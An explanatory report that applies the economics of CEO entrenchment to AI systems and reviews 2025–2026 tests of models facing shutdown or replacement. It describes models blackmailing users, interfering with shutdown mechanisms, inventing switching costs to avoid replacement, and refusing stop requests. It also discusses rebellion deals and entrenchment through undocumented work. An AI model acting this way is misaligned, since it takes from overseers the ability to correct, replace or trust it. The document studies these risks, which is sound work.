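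(18.7 − 7.7) ÷ (100 − 7.7) ≈ 12 percent.

Across all companies, an estimated 4.4 percent of managers a year leave because of poor performance, which is 38 percent of all departures. A second method, which allows for a few such departures even at the best-performing companies, puts the share at 55 percent. Earlier studies typically classed 13 to 21 percent of departures as forced.

These figures include people who chose to leave after bad results as well as those who were dismissed, but shareholders may not care much who made the decision. If Taylor had started from a rate of 4 to 6 percent instead of 2, boards would have looked less reluctant to dismiss managers, though the rate would still have been far below his 13 percent.

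Jenter and Lewellen's method also makes long-serving chief executives look less secure. The rate of forced departures falls from 4.6 percent in the second year of tenure to 1.0 percent after 17 years or more, but the rate of departures caused by performance falls only from 7.0 percent to 5.3 percent. Researchers usually assume that older executives retire by choice, which hides some dismissals. Coles and colleagues may have missed such dismissals because they counted a departure as forced only if the executive was under 60, but their findings also held for a measure of co-option unrelated to tenure.

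Firing managers more often would not always be better, but replacing a chief executive does seem to help on average. Huson, Malatesta and Parrino found in *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (2002) that companies' results improved relative to those of other companies after a change of chief executive, and that share prices rose on average when the change was announced. Some of the improvement in results would probably have happened anyway, because very bad years tend to be followed by better ones, but that doesn't explain the rise in share prices.

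However, boards also fire managers for bad luck, so a board that fires more of them will lose some good ones. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, Jenter and Kanaan studied 1,590 departures from 1993 to 2001 and found that a fall in the industry's performance from its 75th to its 25th percentile raised the chance of dismissal by about half. In *Do Directors Respond to Stock Mispricing?*, Goldman (2023) found that share-price falls containing no information about the company also made a change of chief executive more likely.

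A board that is slow to fire is not necessarily bad for shareholders, who, as Taylor notes, may accept some entrenchment to attract a talented chief executive. Peters and Wagner found that each extra percentage point of dismissal risk was associated with about 7 percent more pay. Raising the risk from 2 percent to 13 percent would therefore increase pay by about three-quarters if the relationship held over so wide a range, which is doubtful.

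### Making the company depend less on one person

In the plant example from Shleifer and Vishny's model, the manager invested 5.48 instead of the best amount of 1.44, which cut the firm's value from 1.44 to 0.14. A cap on her budget would have prevented most of the damage, even if the board had set it badly. The firm would have been worth 1.32 with a cap at half the best amount and 1.19 with a cap at twice the best amount.

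Shleifer and Vishny think this explains why head offices give their divisions fixed budgets, or demand a higher return from new projects than the money costs. Rationing also slows a manager down, so her superiors can see some results before giving her more money. The drawback is that some good projects never go ahead. They also note that head offices ration divisions more often than boards ration chief executives, and a cap on spending doesn't stop a manager from making herself indispensable through unwritten promises.

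A board can also prepare a better successor. If the replacement's ability in the example were 1.1 instead of 1.0, the manager would invest 3.13 and the firm would be worth 1.12. Extra investment would widen the gap between the two managers by less, so she would gain less from it. But the chief executive often supervises the people who might replace her and has a reason to hold back the most able of them, so directors who want a real choice need to know the deputies directly.

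Boards might also hire a successor from outside the company. Huson and colleagues found larger improvements when they did, although companies in worse trouble may both be more likely to hire an outsider and have more room to recover. Shleifer and Vishny argue that by choosing a chief executive, the board largely chooses what she will invest in. A board that wants its railroad to pay dividends, for example, shouldn't appoint someone who has spent her whole career upgrading track.

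### Making departure routine

A retirement age or fixed term lets directors replace a chief executive without having to turn against a colleague. This should remove much of the personal disincentive that Taylor thinks holds them back. Custom already has some of this effect, since Jenter and Lewellen find that departures unrelated to performance peak at around 64 to 66. The rise in share prices after the deaths of older, long-serving chief executives suggests that a firmer rule would help some companies.

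A fixed rule also removes good managers, and a manager who knows when she will leave has less reason to care what happens afterward. A bigger problem is that the board can usually waive the rule, and will most want to when the company depends on her. In the plant example, shareholders do better by keeping her once the plant is built, so the board would extend her term. If she foresees this, the rule gives her another reason to overinvest. The rule works better if only the shareholders can waive it, and better still if the board has also limited what she can spend.

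Term limits for directors can have the opposite effect from term limits for the chief executive. If directors serve 12-year terms that expire evenly, then after a chief executive's first six years, half the board will have joined under that executive. With eight-year terms, three-quarters will have. New directors may bring fresh ideas, but they make the board more co-opted by Coles and colleagues' measure.

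### Committing the manager to pay out cash

Debt limits how much cash a manager can waste, and she may choose to borrow to deter a takeover. Suppose a company produces 100 in cash a year and has worthwhile uses for 40, and the manager would spend the other 60 on projects that earn nothing. A hostile buyer could gain 60 a year by stopping her. If she borrows enough to owe 50 a year in interest and pays the borrowed money out to shareholders, she can waste only 10, and a takeover may no longer be worth the trouble.

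Debt is a more convincing commitment to pay out cash than a promise of higher dividends, because a board can cut a dividend whenever it likes, while lenders can go to court if the company misses an interest payment. Economists use this argument to explain why entrenched managers borrow at all. The manager gives up some of her rents to keep the rest, which she has no reason to do unless someone threatens to remove her. Debt can therefore strengthen existing discipline, but a fully entrenched manager won't take it on voluntarily.

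Debt is dangerous in a bad year. If a company owes its lenders 50 and its cash falls from 100 to 70, it has only 20 left for worthwhile projects that need 40. If cash falls below 50, it can't pay its lenders. A manager who fears that may overpay to acquire a steadier business, as indebted firms seem to have done after the antitakeover laws.

### Why more shares can make things worse

Owning more shares makes a manager less wasteful, but it also exposes her to more of the firm's risk and gives her more votes to use against her own removal. In the plant example, these effects grow together.

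| Manager's stake | Investment she chooses | Firm value before her pay | Her loss if shares in a $100 million company fall 30% | Share of the other votes needed to outvote her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.48 | 0.14 | $1.5 million | 53% |
| 10% | 3.03 | 1.15 | $3 million | 56% |
| 20% | 2.07 | 1.38 | $6 million | 63% |
| 30% | 1.80 | 1.42 | $9 million | 71% |

*The investment and firm value use the units of the plant example. The last column assumes that every share votes.*

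Most of the gain in firm value comes from the first few percentage points of the manager's stake. Raising her stake from 20 to 30 percent adds only 0.04 to the firm's value but makes her considerably harder to outvote. Many small shareholders don't vote, so her block counts for more than the table suggests.

Morck, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Management Ownership and Market Valuation*, found a similar turning point in 1980 data on 371 Fortune 500 companies. They measured value by Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its physical assets. Q averaged 0.85 across the companies. It rose by about 0.3 as the board's combined shareholding rose from zero to 5 percent, fell by about the same amount between 5 and 25 percent, and then rose again slowly. They suggest that larger holdings often come with the conditions for entrenchment, such as votes and control of the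 board, and that holdings beyond 25 percent add little further entrenchment.

The evidence for the rise up to 5 percent seems stronger than the evidence for the fall after it. Morck and colleagues chose the turning points mainly because they fitted the data best, and the fall was not statistically significant when they measured profits instead of Q. A single year's data also can't show whether ownership changed the companies' value or the reverse. But Morck and colleagues cite a 1979 report that no company in which insiders owned more than 30 percent had ever fallen to a hostile takeover, which makes it plausible that votes entrench managers.

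Votes aren't the only source of entrenchment either. Among older companies, Q was lower where a member of the founding family was in charge.

Stock options avoid some of these problems. They carry no votes until the manager turns them into shares, and they reward risk. Suppose an option lets her buy a share for $100. If the price is equally likely to end at $90 or $110, the option is worth $5 on average. If it is equally likely to end at $70 or $130, the option is worth $15, even though the average share price is still $100. This reward can offset a manager's caution. Low found that caution in Delaware was concentrated where pay gave little reward for volatility, which suggests that it does. Too many options can make her reckless, especially if they will be worthless unless the price jumps. So a board has to know whether its manager is too timid or too wasteful before deciding how to pay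 her.

### Who puts pressure on the directors?

Bates, Becher and Wilson (2016), in *Performance-Based Turnover on Corporate Boards*, find that directors are more likely to leave after poor results, especially where a large outside shareholder is active. Those who leave are then less likely to get other board seats. This gives directors a reason to act against a failing manager, but it may also give them a reason to leave before the trouble becomes public. *The Dark Side of Outside Directors* reports that companies did worse after directors unexpectedly left, and were more likely to have to correct their accounts. The directors may have caused some of this by leaving, or they may have seen it coming.

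Outside pressure can also make up for a weak board. In *Alternative Mechanisms for Corporate Control*, Morck, Shleifer and Vishny found that boards replaced managers who did badly compared with their industry, while hostile takeovers were more common when the whole industry was in trouble. A board that only compares its manager with her rivals may see nothing wrong when the whole industry is failing.

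Activist shareholders, who buy a stake and press for changes, seem to have a similar effect. Graham found that boards stopped losing independence over a chief executive's tenure once activist hedge funds had targeted the company. Jenter and Lewellen found that performance-related departures rose sharply around activist campaigns, and that a smaller drop in performance was enough to trigger one. Activists may pick companies where the chief executive is already in trouble, so their campaigns probably don't account for the whole increase in departures.

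### Changes in the rules since 2025

Recent American rule changes have mostly made it harder for shareholders to challenge directors, though not to vote them out. In March 2025 Delaware changed how its courts treat deals that involve a conflict of interest. If the board of a listed company has found a director independent under stock exchange rules, the court must generally presume that she is disinterested in any deal she is not a party to, unless the challenger can show substantial and specific facts against it. Coles and colleagues' results suggest that this presumption is too strong, since co-opted directors often meet those rules. The presumption applies to lawsuits over deals, not to dismissals, but the same law also narrowed the internal records that shareholders can demand, so they may find it harder to learn how closely a board has been watching its chief executive.

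Texas went further in the same year. A listed company there can now bar shareholders from suing directors on its behalf unless they own a minimum stake, which it can set as high as 3 percent of its shares, or $300 million at a company worth $10 billion. Another Texas law lets listed companies opt in to limits on shareholder proposals. At those companies, an investor can submit a proposal only after holding at least $1 million or 3 percent of the voting shares for six months, and must ask the holders of at least 67 percent of the votes for support. The law exempts director nominations, so a shareholder can still run candidates who would replace the chief executive. But a shareholder who only wants the company to drop its staggered board or poison pill may no longer be able to put that proposal to a vote.

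Large index funds have also become more careful. Investors with more than 5 percent of a company can file a short disclosure form if they don't try to influence control. In February 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, warned that an investor might lose this right by making its votes for directors depend on the company dropping a defence such as a poison pill. BlackRock and Vanguard, two of the largest fund managers, briefly paused their meetings with companies. For the 2026 annual meetings, the regulator also stopped giving its view on most company requests to leave out shareholder proposals, which left companies freer to decide which ones to omit.

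Together, these changes probably leave the removal of managers more to activist funds, which can afford to nominate directors and campaign for them. Turnover among chief executives was high in 2025, so they do not yet appear safer, but that turnover includes retirements, and most of the new rules had been in force for less than a year.

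## Does the comparison with managers hold for AI systems?

The comparison holds only in part. An AI system could become costly to replace, as a manager can. But courts, pay and the prospect of another job restrain managers, and none of these has a clear equivalent for an AI system. In tests from 2025 and 2026, some AI models resisted shutdown or argued against their own replacement. Most of this behaviour looks like an attempt to finish a task, and none of it clearly shows risk aversion or ruin avoidance.

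### Can agency economics tell us anything about AI?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which automated systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, gain influence and eventually leave people without real control. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that such a disaster doesn't fit the large economic literature on agency problems, which typically finds modest rents and losses.

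Hanson thinks it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to what the agent produces. Suppose an agent produces 100 and the principal loses 10 to the agency problem. An agent twice as capable would produce 200 and the principal would lose 20, leaving her 180 instead of 90. She would be worse off only if the loss grew to more than 110. Hanson lists several things that make agency problems harder, including hidden actions, risk aversion, and agents who are unique or can easily coordinate. But he says the literature has not found smarter agents to be worse, other things equal, and that anyone who thinks AI is different should have to show why.

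He gives the example of a rich child, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a kingdom, and doubts that smarter agents would leave the child worse off. Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* with examples of real child monarchs. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his "protector" Richard III. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists find modest losses because they study places where strong institutions punish agents who go too far.

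A list of deposed rulers can't show how often such things happen, or whether children fare worse than adults. But Armstrong's main point seems right, and it applies to the evidence on managers too. Airgas's board kept its poison pill because a court allowed it, and would presumably have given it up if the court had ruled otherwise. Protected managers let profits fall, but they had no way to take the company from its owners.

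Economic models of agency also leave out much of what people fear from AI. They usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, whereas a common worry about AI is that it will find a harmful action nobody thought of. They also rarely make the agent more capable than the principal. The agents in these models have only a few actions to choose from, even though, as Hanson rightly notes, they often reason perfectly. The chief executive in Inderst and Mueller's model can work or shirk, and stay or leave. Being smarter would not give her another option, so models like this can't be used to work out whether smarter agents are more dangerous.

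Employment contracts leave a lot out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares these gaps with gaps in an AI system's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training. A worker paid for each box she carries will walk around a vase in her path, although her contract doesn't mention vases. She expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

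Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield write that penalties imposed from outside "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". They hope designers can instead build in something like shame, by making a system count it as a loss when it predicts that people would judge an action wrongful. They also expect that a more strategic system might withhold information to stop people from rewriting its reward. This is similar to a chief executive hiding that she is wrong for the job.

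In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue for applying agency economics to AI systems. AI agents often have information that is hard for a supervisor to check, and their goals may differ from the supervisor's. In one of the paper's examples, an employer can't see how hard a gold miner works. Offering a $100 bonus for a good find persuades the miner to work hard and raises the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. But this works only because the miner can keep the $100 and values it. Rauba and colleagues admit it is unclear what a "contract" with an AI system would be. Agency economics therefore seems more useful for explaining why an AI system might not do what its principal wants than for fixing the problem.

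### How an AI system's position differs from a manager's

We can ask whether the mechanisms that protect managers would also protect an AI system, even if we can't predict how large the losses would be. A manager builds a specialised plant because of the position she is in, so the answer depends on how closely an AI system's position resembles hers. The comparison in this table and the inferences that follow are this report's own, except where the text names a source.

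| | Chief executive | AI system today |
|---|---|---|
| Life outside the post | Other jobs, retirement and a reputation | None, unless somebody runs it elsewhere |
| Legal liability | Courts can fine her or hold her to a contract | Falls on the people and companies behind it |
| Money | Owns her pay, shares and severance | Cannot legally own anything |
| Copying and storage | Cannot be in two places or wait in storage | Developers can run many copies, or store a model and restart it |
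| Inspection and alteration | The board can question her but not change her preferences | Developers can read and change its parameters, but only partly understand them |

A manager's rents depend on her next-best job. An AI system has no such job, but it may have a task, and removal may make that task less likely to succeed. If the system has a 90 percent chance of finishing its task and a successor would have an 85 percent chance, removal lowers the chance of success by 5 points. If there is no successor, removal lowers it by 90 points. Once the task is finished, removal no longer affects its success. A system that resists removal only for the sake of its task should therefore resist most when it has no successor and not at all once the task is finished, whereas a ruin-avoiding agent would resist in all three cases.

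Developers can also train a system to respond differently to removal, which no board can do to a chief executive. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a model to treat its continued operation as worth preserving. When shutdown came up, the model argued against it by citing accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. If training can create this behaviour, it can probably weaken it too. But a system trained not to object could still be just as inclined to resist when it has the opportunity.

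### Would the same mechanisms protect an AI system?

Managers make their firms steadier because they could lose their jobs after a bad year. An AI system would benefit from steadiness only if its operators removed it for bad results, and it would respond only if it took its own removal into account. Some operators do remove systems for bad results. A company might drop a coding agent after one serious failure, which would favour dull, safe solutions over better but riskier ones. But developers also retire models that work well, and steady results would not prevent this. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the company, which develops the Claude models, has to retire old ones because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

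Running many copies of a model complicates the comparison further. If 1,000 copies each have an independent 10 percent chance of being stopped today, about 100 will stop, and some will almost certainly keep running. A system that cared only whether some copy kept running would be as well diversified as a shareholder with many stocks. But when the developer retires the model, all 1,000 copies stop at once, so having copies doesn't protect against the most serious kind of removal.

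To make herself costly to replace, a manager needs control over resources that a successor couldn't use as well. An AI system that writes a company's software may have such control, particularly if nobody else understands the code. But its successor is often more capable, which reverses the effect of investment in Shleifer and Vishny's model. Expanding the plant widened the manager's lead over her replacement only because she was more capable. If the replacement were more capable, the expansion would widen the replacement's lead instead. A system facing a better successor could protect itself only by making its work unusually hard for others to take over, for example by leaving it undocumented.

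An AI system can also become entrenched without doing anything to cause it. Anthropic notes that some users find a particular model especially useful or compelling even when newer ones are more capable. A company that builds its procedures around one model's behavior may keep it for years because switching is expensive. This seems the most likely form of entrenchment today, because it doesn't require the system to have any motive.

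Managers and AI systems would block their removal by different means. Managers use tools the law gives them, such as votes and poison pills. An AI system has no such rights, so it would have to persuade people or misuse its technical access, and operators can make this much harder by keeping the shutdown controls out of its reach. An AI system's defences are therefore weaker than a manager's in ordinary conditions. But a court can order a board to withdraw its poison pill, while no such order would restrain a system that had escaped its operators' control.

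A manager who expects to lose her job anyway may still refuse to gamble, because a spectacular failure could end her career. An AI system with no role beyond its current post would have nothing more to lose, so if it wanted to keep running, it would have more reason than a manager to gamble. A scheduled retirement date could put a system in this position however well it performed. The system would still have something to lose if good behaviour meant storage and bad behaviour meant deletion, provided it cared about the difference.

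### What have tests found?

Researchers have put AI models in fictional scenarios where the models face shutdown or replacement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls that in the previous year's experiments, models from across the industry misbehaved, and in some scenarios blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its continued existence by ethical means, but behaved in concerning ways when the test gave it no other option.

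This looks like a manager gambling once every safe plan has failed. The researchers had removed the safe options, so the result shows what the model could do in such a situation rather than how often it would get into one. Changes in training also seem to have made a difference. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says its models have stopped engaging in blackmail in these tests since Claude Haiku 4.5, though this is the developer's own claim about a kind of test it knew about. Lynch and colleagues later reported other kinds of failure in newer models, including sabotaged code and help with fraud.

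*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. In the most extreme case, a model did so 97 percent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. The wording and placement of the instruction strongly affected how often models interfered.

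Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* used a similar test to look for the cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve some maths problems, but a shutdown would come before it could submit its answers. Researchers then varied what they told it.

| What the model knew | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| It should allow a shutdown if one came | 84% |
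| Allowing a shutdown mattered more than the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| It should shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

*Each row covers about 1,000 trials. Any other action counted as non-compliance, even if the model complied later.*

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time under the last three conditions. Google DeepMind concluded that the models had resisted because their instructions conflicted, not because of a drive to survive. The results fit the prediction for a system that resists only to complete its task, because resistance disappeared when the task was finished or no longer took priority.

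Zero failures in 1,000 trials is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent, and Google DeepMind does not claim that its instructions would work everywhere. Critics in the discussion of the post argued that an AI system that works out that shutdown would stop it from finishing a task has already followed the reasoning that people worry about, and that it may comply only because it gives more weight to a clear instruction. This objection is serious, since nobody can write a clear instruction for every situation. But it concerns systems that avoid shutdown as a means to something else, so it doesn't show that any of these models treated removal as bad in itself.

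### Judging its own replacement

A chief executive who argues against a takeover may believe her own arguments. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models for this kind of bias by asking each to make the same decision twice. The model first acted as a system already in use and decided whether a slightly better system should replace it. It then acted as the better system and decided again from the same performance figures. The researchers counted a model as biased when it chose to keep the old system in the first role and to replace it in the second.

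Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 percent of 1,000 scenarios. They often invented costs of switching in the first role and dismissed those costs in the second. The rate was 77.7 percent for one version of Grok 4 and 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, though, because in another test Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to let nearly any rival replace it, including some with worse results.

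The models may have been arguing for whichever role they were given. Migliarini and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking the models to judge as outsiders. For the most biased models, the answers given as outsiders mostly matched those given as the replacement, but not those given as the existing system. So the bias came mainly from the role that faced removal, although the models could still have been imitating how a threatened system might be expected to talk.

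The bias also fell as the replacement's advantage grew, which should not have happened if these models had been ruin-avoiding agents. In two versions of a Qwen model, it fell by 9 to 17 percentage points when the researchers described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the existing system. An instruction to accept replacement cut it from 77 percent to 32 percent in one version and from 33 percent to 3 percent in the other.

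### How often do models refuse to stop in ordinary work?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems in conditions closer to everyday use. It inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents doing software work and tested seven models 63,000 times. The models could check whether a request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on another and 1.4 percent on recorded sessions with real developers. The rate reached 11.7 percent for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set of tasks, but was at most 0.3 percent in all three settings for GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5.

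Refusals were more common when the models could not check the request. On the second set of tasks, Fable 5's refusal rate rose from zero to 23 percent. But some suspicion is sensible, just as a manager who ignored a forged dismissal letter would not be entrenching herself. When the researchers planted fake stop requests in files that the models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Fable 5 did so in only one.

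The models' stated reasons also point mostly to the task. On the second set of tasks, 39 percent of the refusals described the request as suspicious and 22 percent put the task first. The results have no separate category for survival, though 8 to 17 percent of refusals fell under "other", and many gave no reason. Some models checked the request, found that it was genuine and still carried on, often citing unfinished work. Stated reasons may not be the real causes, but it would be odd for so many refusals to mention unfinished work if it had nothing to do with why the models refused.

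Models were least likely to refuse when they were told that the task had been cancelled. We would expect this if they were pursuing the task, since cancellation leaves nothing to finish. But the cancellation message didn't mention terminating the agent, so it may also have seemed less threatening than the other messages.

Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only whether a model stops when asked. A system that persuaded its operator never to ask would have scored perfectly. Similarly, a chief executive who fills her board with friends doesn't have to refuse dismissal, because the board is unlikely to try to dismiss her.

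### Did the tests create the behaviour?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that many claims of scheming rest on anecdotes and that studies often lack hypotheses and control conditions, though it accepts that future AI systems may scheme. This criticism applies most strongly to scenarios that leave a model only one way to avoid replacement, and less to the newer studies by Migliarini and Biyani, which vary the conditions and count how often the behaviour occurs.

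Models may also recognise that they are in a test. In the Google DeepMind study, Gemini considered whether the shutdown was part of the real puzzle in a third of the cases where it failed to comply immediately. That could have made resistance look like the right answer. In other tests, a model that recognised an evaluation might behave better than usual. Biyani and colleagues asked two other AI models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The estimates averaged about 95 percent for the first set of programming tasks and 97.5 percent for the second. The average for the recorded developer sessions was 79 percent, close to the estimate for genuine use. Models still refused in some of those sessions, so the behaviour doesn't seem to depend on an obviously artificial setting.

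### Do the results show risk aversion or ruin avoidance?

None of these studies can show that a model is risk-averse, because none lets a model choose between gambles that affect whether it keeps running. A model that argues for keeping the existing system may look cautious, but it could be protecting its position, playing a role or overestimating the cost of switching.

The evidence counts against ruin avoidance in the models tested, but it isn't decisive. Models accepted shutdown when they had clear instructions or had finished their work, and they were less biased when their successor was better. A ruin-avoiding agent that believed the threat should have done none of this. But it might comply if it thought it was only being tested, or that its developers would retrain it for resisting. So we can learn little about such an agent from its good behaviour in a test it can recognise.

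A model's pursuit of its assigned task explains most of the results on shutdown, but it explains the results on replacement less well, because the models in Migliarini and colleagues' study had no unfinished work to protect, only a role. Researchers could test this explanation more directly by promising the model that another system will finish its task equally well. If the model still resisted, they could vary the chance of removal and the benefit of accepting it to see whether its choice changed.

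## Could payment or preservation make an AI system accept replacement?

Payment might persuade an AI system to accept replacement if the system values what money can buy and expects the developer to pay. Keeping a copy of a retired system might also help if the system specifically resists deletion. Neither would persuade a system that treats shutdown itself as ruin. The evidence is still limited, mostly to models' answers to hypothetical gambles and one company's early experience of retiring its models.

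### Paying a system not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, considers a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. In their example, the system wants only to make paperclips. If it pursues this goal openly, its developers will modify it or shut it down, so it loses little by trying to escape their control, even if it will probably fail. Thornley and MacAskill suggest giving such a system something to lose by paying it for its work and letting it spend the money largely as it likes.

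Paying a risk-neutral system to accept replacement would be far too expensive. Suppose rebelling would give it a 50 percent chance of seizing all the resources in the universe, and it would get nothing if it failed. On average, it would gain half of all resources by rebelling, so the developer would have to offer more than half. The system might not believe such an offer, and a misaligned system that received so much could soon seize the rest.

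Forethought therefore proposes training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power. The target is constant absolute risk aversion, which means that a system's attitude to a given gamble stays the same as it grows richer. If *w* is the system's wealth in dollars, the main example uses the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

Utility is 0 with no money, 0.63 with $100 and 0.98 with $400, and it never reaches 1 however much money the system has. A system with these preferences would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100.

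Suppose the system has a 50 percent chance of rebelling successfully and sees only a 51 percent chance that people will pay it as promised. Success would bring so much that its utility is practically 1, and failure would leave it with 0, so rebelling is worth 0.5. Cooperating for a payment of *x* dollars is worth more if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

Therefore, e^(−0.01x) must be below 0.01 ÷ 0.51, so *x* must be above 100 × ln(51), or about $393.18. An offer of $394 is enough, even though rebelling gives a 50 percent chance of everything. More generally, if *p* is the chance of payment and *q* the chance of a successful rebellion, the payment must exceed 100 × ln(p ÷ (p − q)).

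| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Offer needed, risk-neutral system | Offer needed, square-root utility | Offer needed, u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% of all resources | 25% of all resources | $69 |
| 50% | 90% | 56% | 31% | $81 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% | 96% | $393 |
| 90% | 95% | 95% | 90% | $294 |
| 99% | 95% | None is enough | None is enough | None is enough |

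A developer needs a system that values even the whole universe little more than a few hundred dollars. The square-root utility that described a risk-averse manager earlier doesn't meet this requirement, because it has no upper limit and a large enough prize can still tempt her.

If the system discounts future payments at 10 percent a year, $394 today equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. A system 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Forethought thinks could still be worth paying for very capable work. A system can also be too risk-averse. If the formula used 0.1 instead of 0.01, the system would prefer a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 percent chance of getting $394 for cooperating.

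### What the calculation assumes

The price is low only if a system that resists and fails is left with nothing. If it would still have $50 after failing, rebelling would be worth about 0.70 to it, and no offer would be enough unless the system thought it had more than a 70 percent chance of being paid. A golden parachute creates the same problem when it pays a manager who fought the takeover and lost.

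The system must also think it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in resisting. A larger offer can't make up for a lack of trust. At a 51 percent chance of payment, raising the offer from $394 to $1 million raises the value of cooperating only from 0.50 to 0.51. But trust is hard to earn, because developers control most of what a system sees, and both developers and users make AI systems offers they don't intend to keep. Forethought recommends actually paying AI systems, both during training and in use. It also suggests a charitable trust with a legal duty to fulfil their reasonable requests or, more ambitiously, letting them own property and enter into contracts. The sums are small, so a developer could build a long record of paying them.

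The system also has to value what the payment buys. Money is useful for most goals, including making paperclips. Paying a system in points that the developer controls would be cheaper, but Forethought warns that a system might care about both points and paperclips, and still rebel for the paperclips. Training it on real resources should make this less likely. A rational, well-informed system that wanted as many paperclips as possible on average would also want as much money as possible on average, so training that changed its attitude to money would probably have to change its attitude to paperclips too. The proposal relies heavily on this conjecture.

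### When shutdown itself is ruin

In this calculation, failure is bad only because it leaves the system without resources. A system might also count its own shutdown as a loss, whatever happened to its money. Let *L* be the size of that loss, on the scale where unlimited money is worth 1. If the system accepts replacement, it suffers the loss for certain. If it resists with an even chance of success, it suffers the loss half the time. It accepts only if

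p × u(x) − L > 0.5 − 0.5 × L.

Since u(x) can't exceed 1, no payment is enough unless *L* is below 2 × (p − 0.5). For a system that thinks payment is 51 percent likely, that limit is 0.02, so even a slight dislike of shutdown is enough to make it refuse. For a system certain of payment, the limit is 1. A ruin-avoiding agent refuses every offer because no finite *L* is large enough to describe its loss.

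The effect of payment depends largely on whether the developer is asking the system to keep working or to accept replacement. The 10 cents a day is a wage for continued work. A ruin-avoiding agent might do that work for nothing, because rebellion could get it shut down and cooperation would keep it running. Once the developer schedules its replacement, cooperation leads to certain shutdown, and the same agent would resist however small its chance of success. A developer could therefore pay a system for years, see only good behaviour, and learn very little about how it would respond to retirement.

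In the online discussion of the proposal, one critic argues that the developer is a continuing danger to the system because it might take away the system's wealth by accident or after a change of policy. Even a 1 percent yearly chance of this adds up to about 40 percent over 50 years, so a single escape attempt could look safer. Defenders reply that the system in the example cares about little beyond its next few hundred dollars, which it would probably receive long before anything went wrong. That reply seems right for money, but a system that valued its own survival might not be satisfied so quickly, and then the critic's argument would apply.

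### Very capable systems and delayed attempts

A system will rebel if it is more confident that rebellion would succeed than that it would be paid, and Forethought accepts that extremely powerful AI could be in this position. It hopes developers can make deals with less powerful systems first, or with the same systems earlier in training. Those systems would have to consider that an apparent opportunity to rebel might be a test, or that somebody might be watching. Developers could pay them to reveal any misaligned goals, or to do the safety research needed for their successors.

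Such deals may only delay an attempt at rebellion. Suppose a system thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its developer will pay, and its chance of a successful rebellion is 50 percent this year and 95 percent next year. It would accept $81 now and refuse any sum a year later. Some critics would therefore prefer early systems to take more risks, because a failed takeover would do more to convince the public of the danger than a system that admits to bad goals in return for money. Defenders of the deals answer that a system will only try if it has a real chance of success, so the critics' approach means accepting a real chance of disaster.

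An AI system that is about to be replaced may act against its developer while its chances of success are still poor. It can't wait until it is stronger, as a system that expects to remain in use could. The developer could catch such an attempt more easily but would also face more attempts.

If a system accepts a paid deal and reveals that it is misaligned, the developer may retrain it until it stops accepting such deals. Critics worry that this retraining would favour systems that hide their goals better. It would also punish the system for being honest, when the developer had meant to reward it.

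### Outsiders, unpredictable events and excessive caution

If a few hundred dollars can buy a system's cooperation, a criminal or a foreign government might buy it too. Forethought replies that the system will usually trust its developer more. A system that thought its developer was 51 percent likely to pay it $394 would reject an outsider's offer of the whole universe if it thought the outsider was at most 50 percent likely to pay. An outsider's message could also be a test.

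The same arithmetic works against a developer who has lost the system's trust. If the system estimated a 51 percent chance that its developer would pay and a 60 percent chance that an outsider would, an outsider's offer of $190 would be worth more to it than anything the developer could promise. The developer would have to make its promises more credible, perhaps by keeping its earlier ones.

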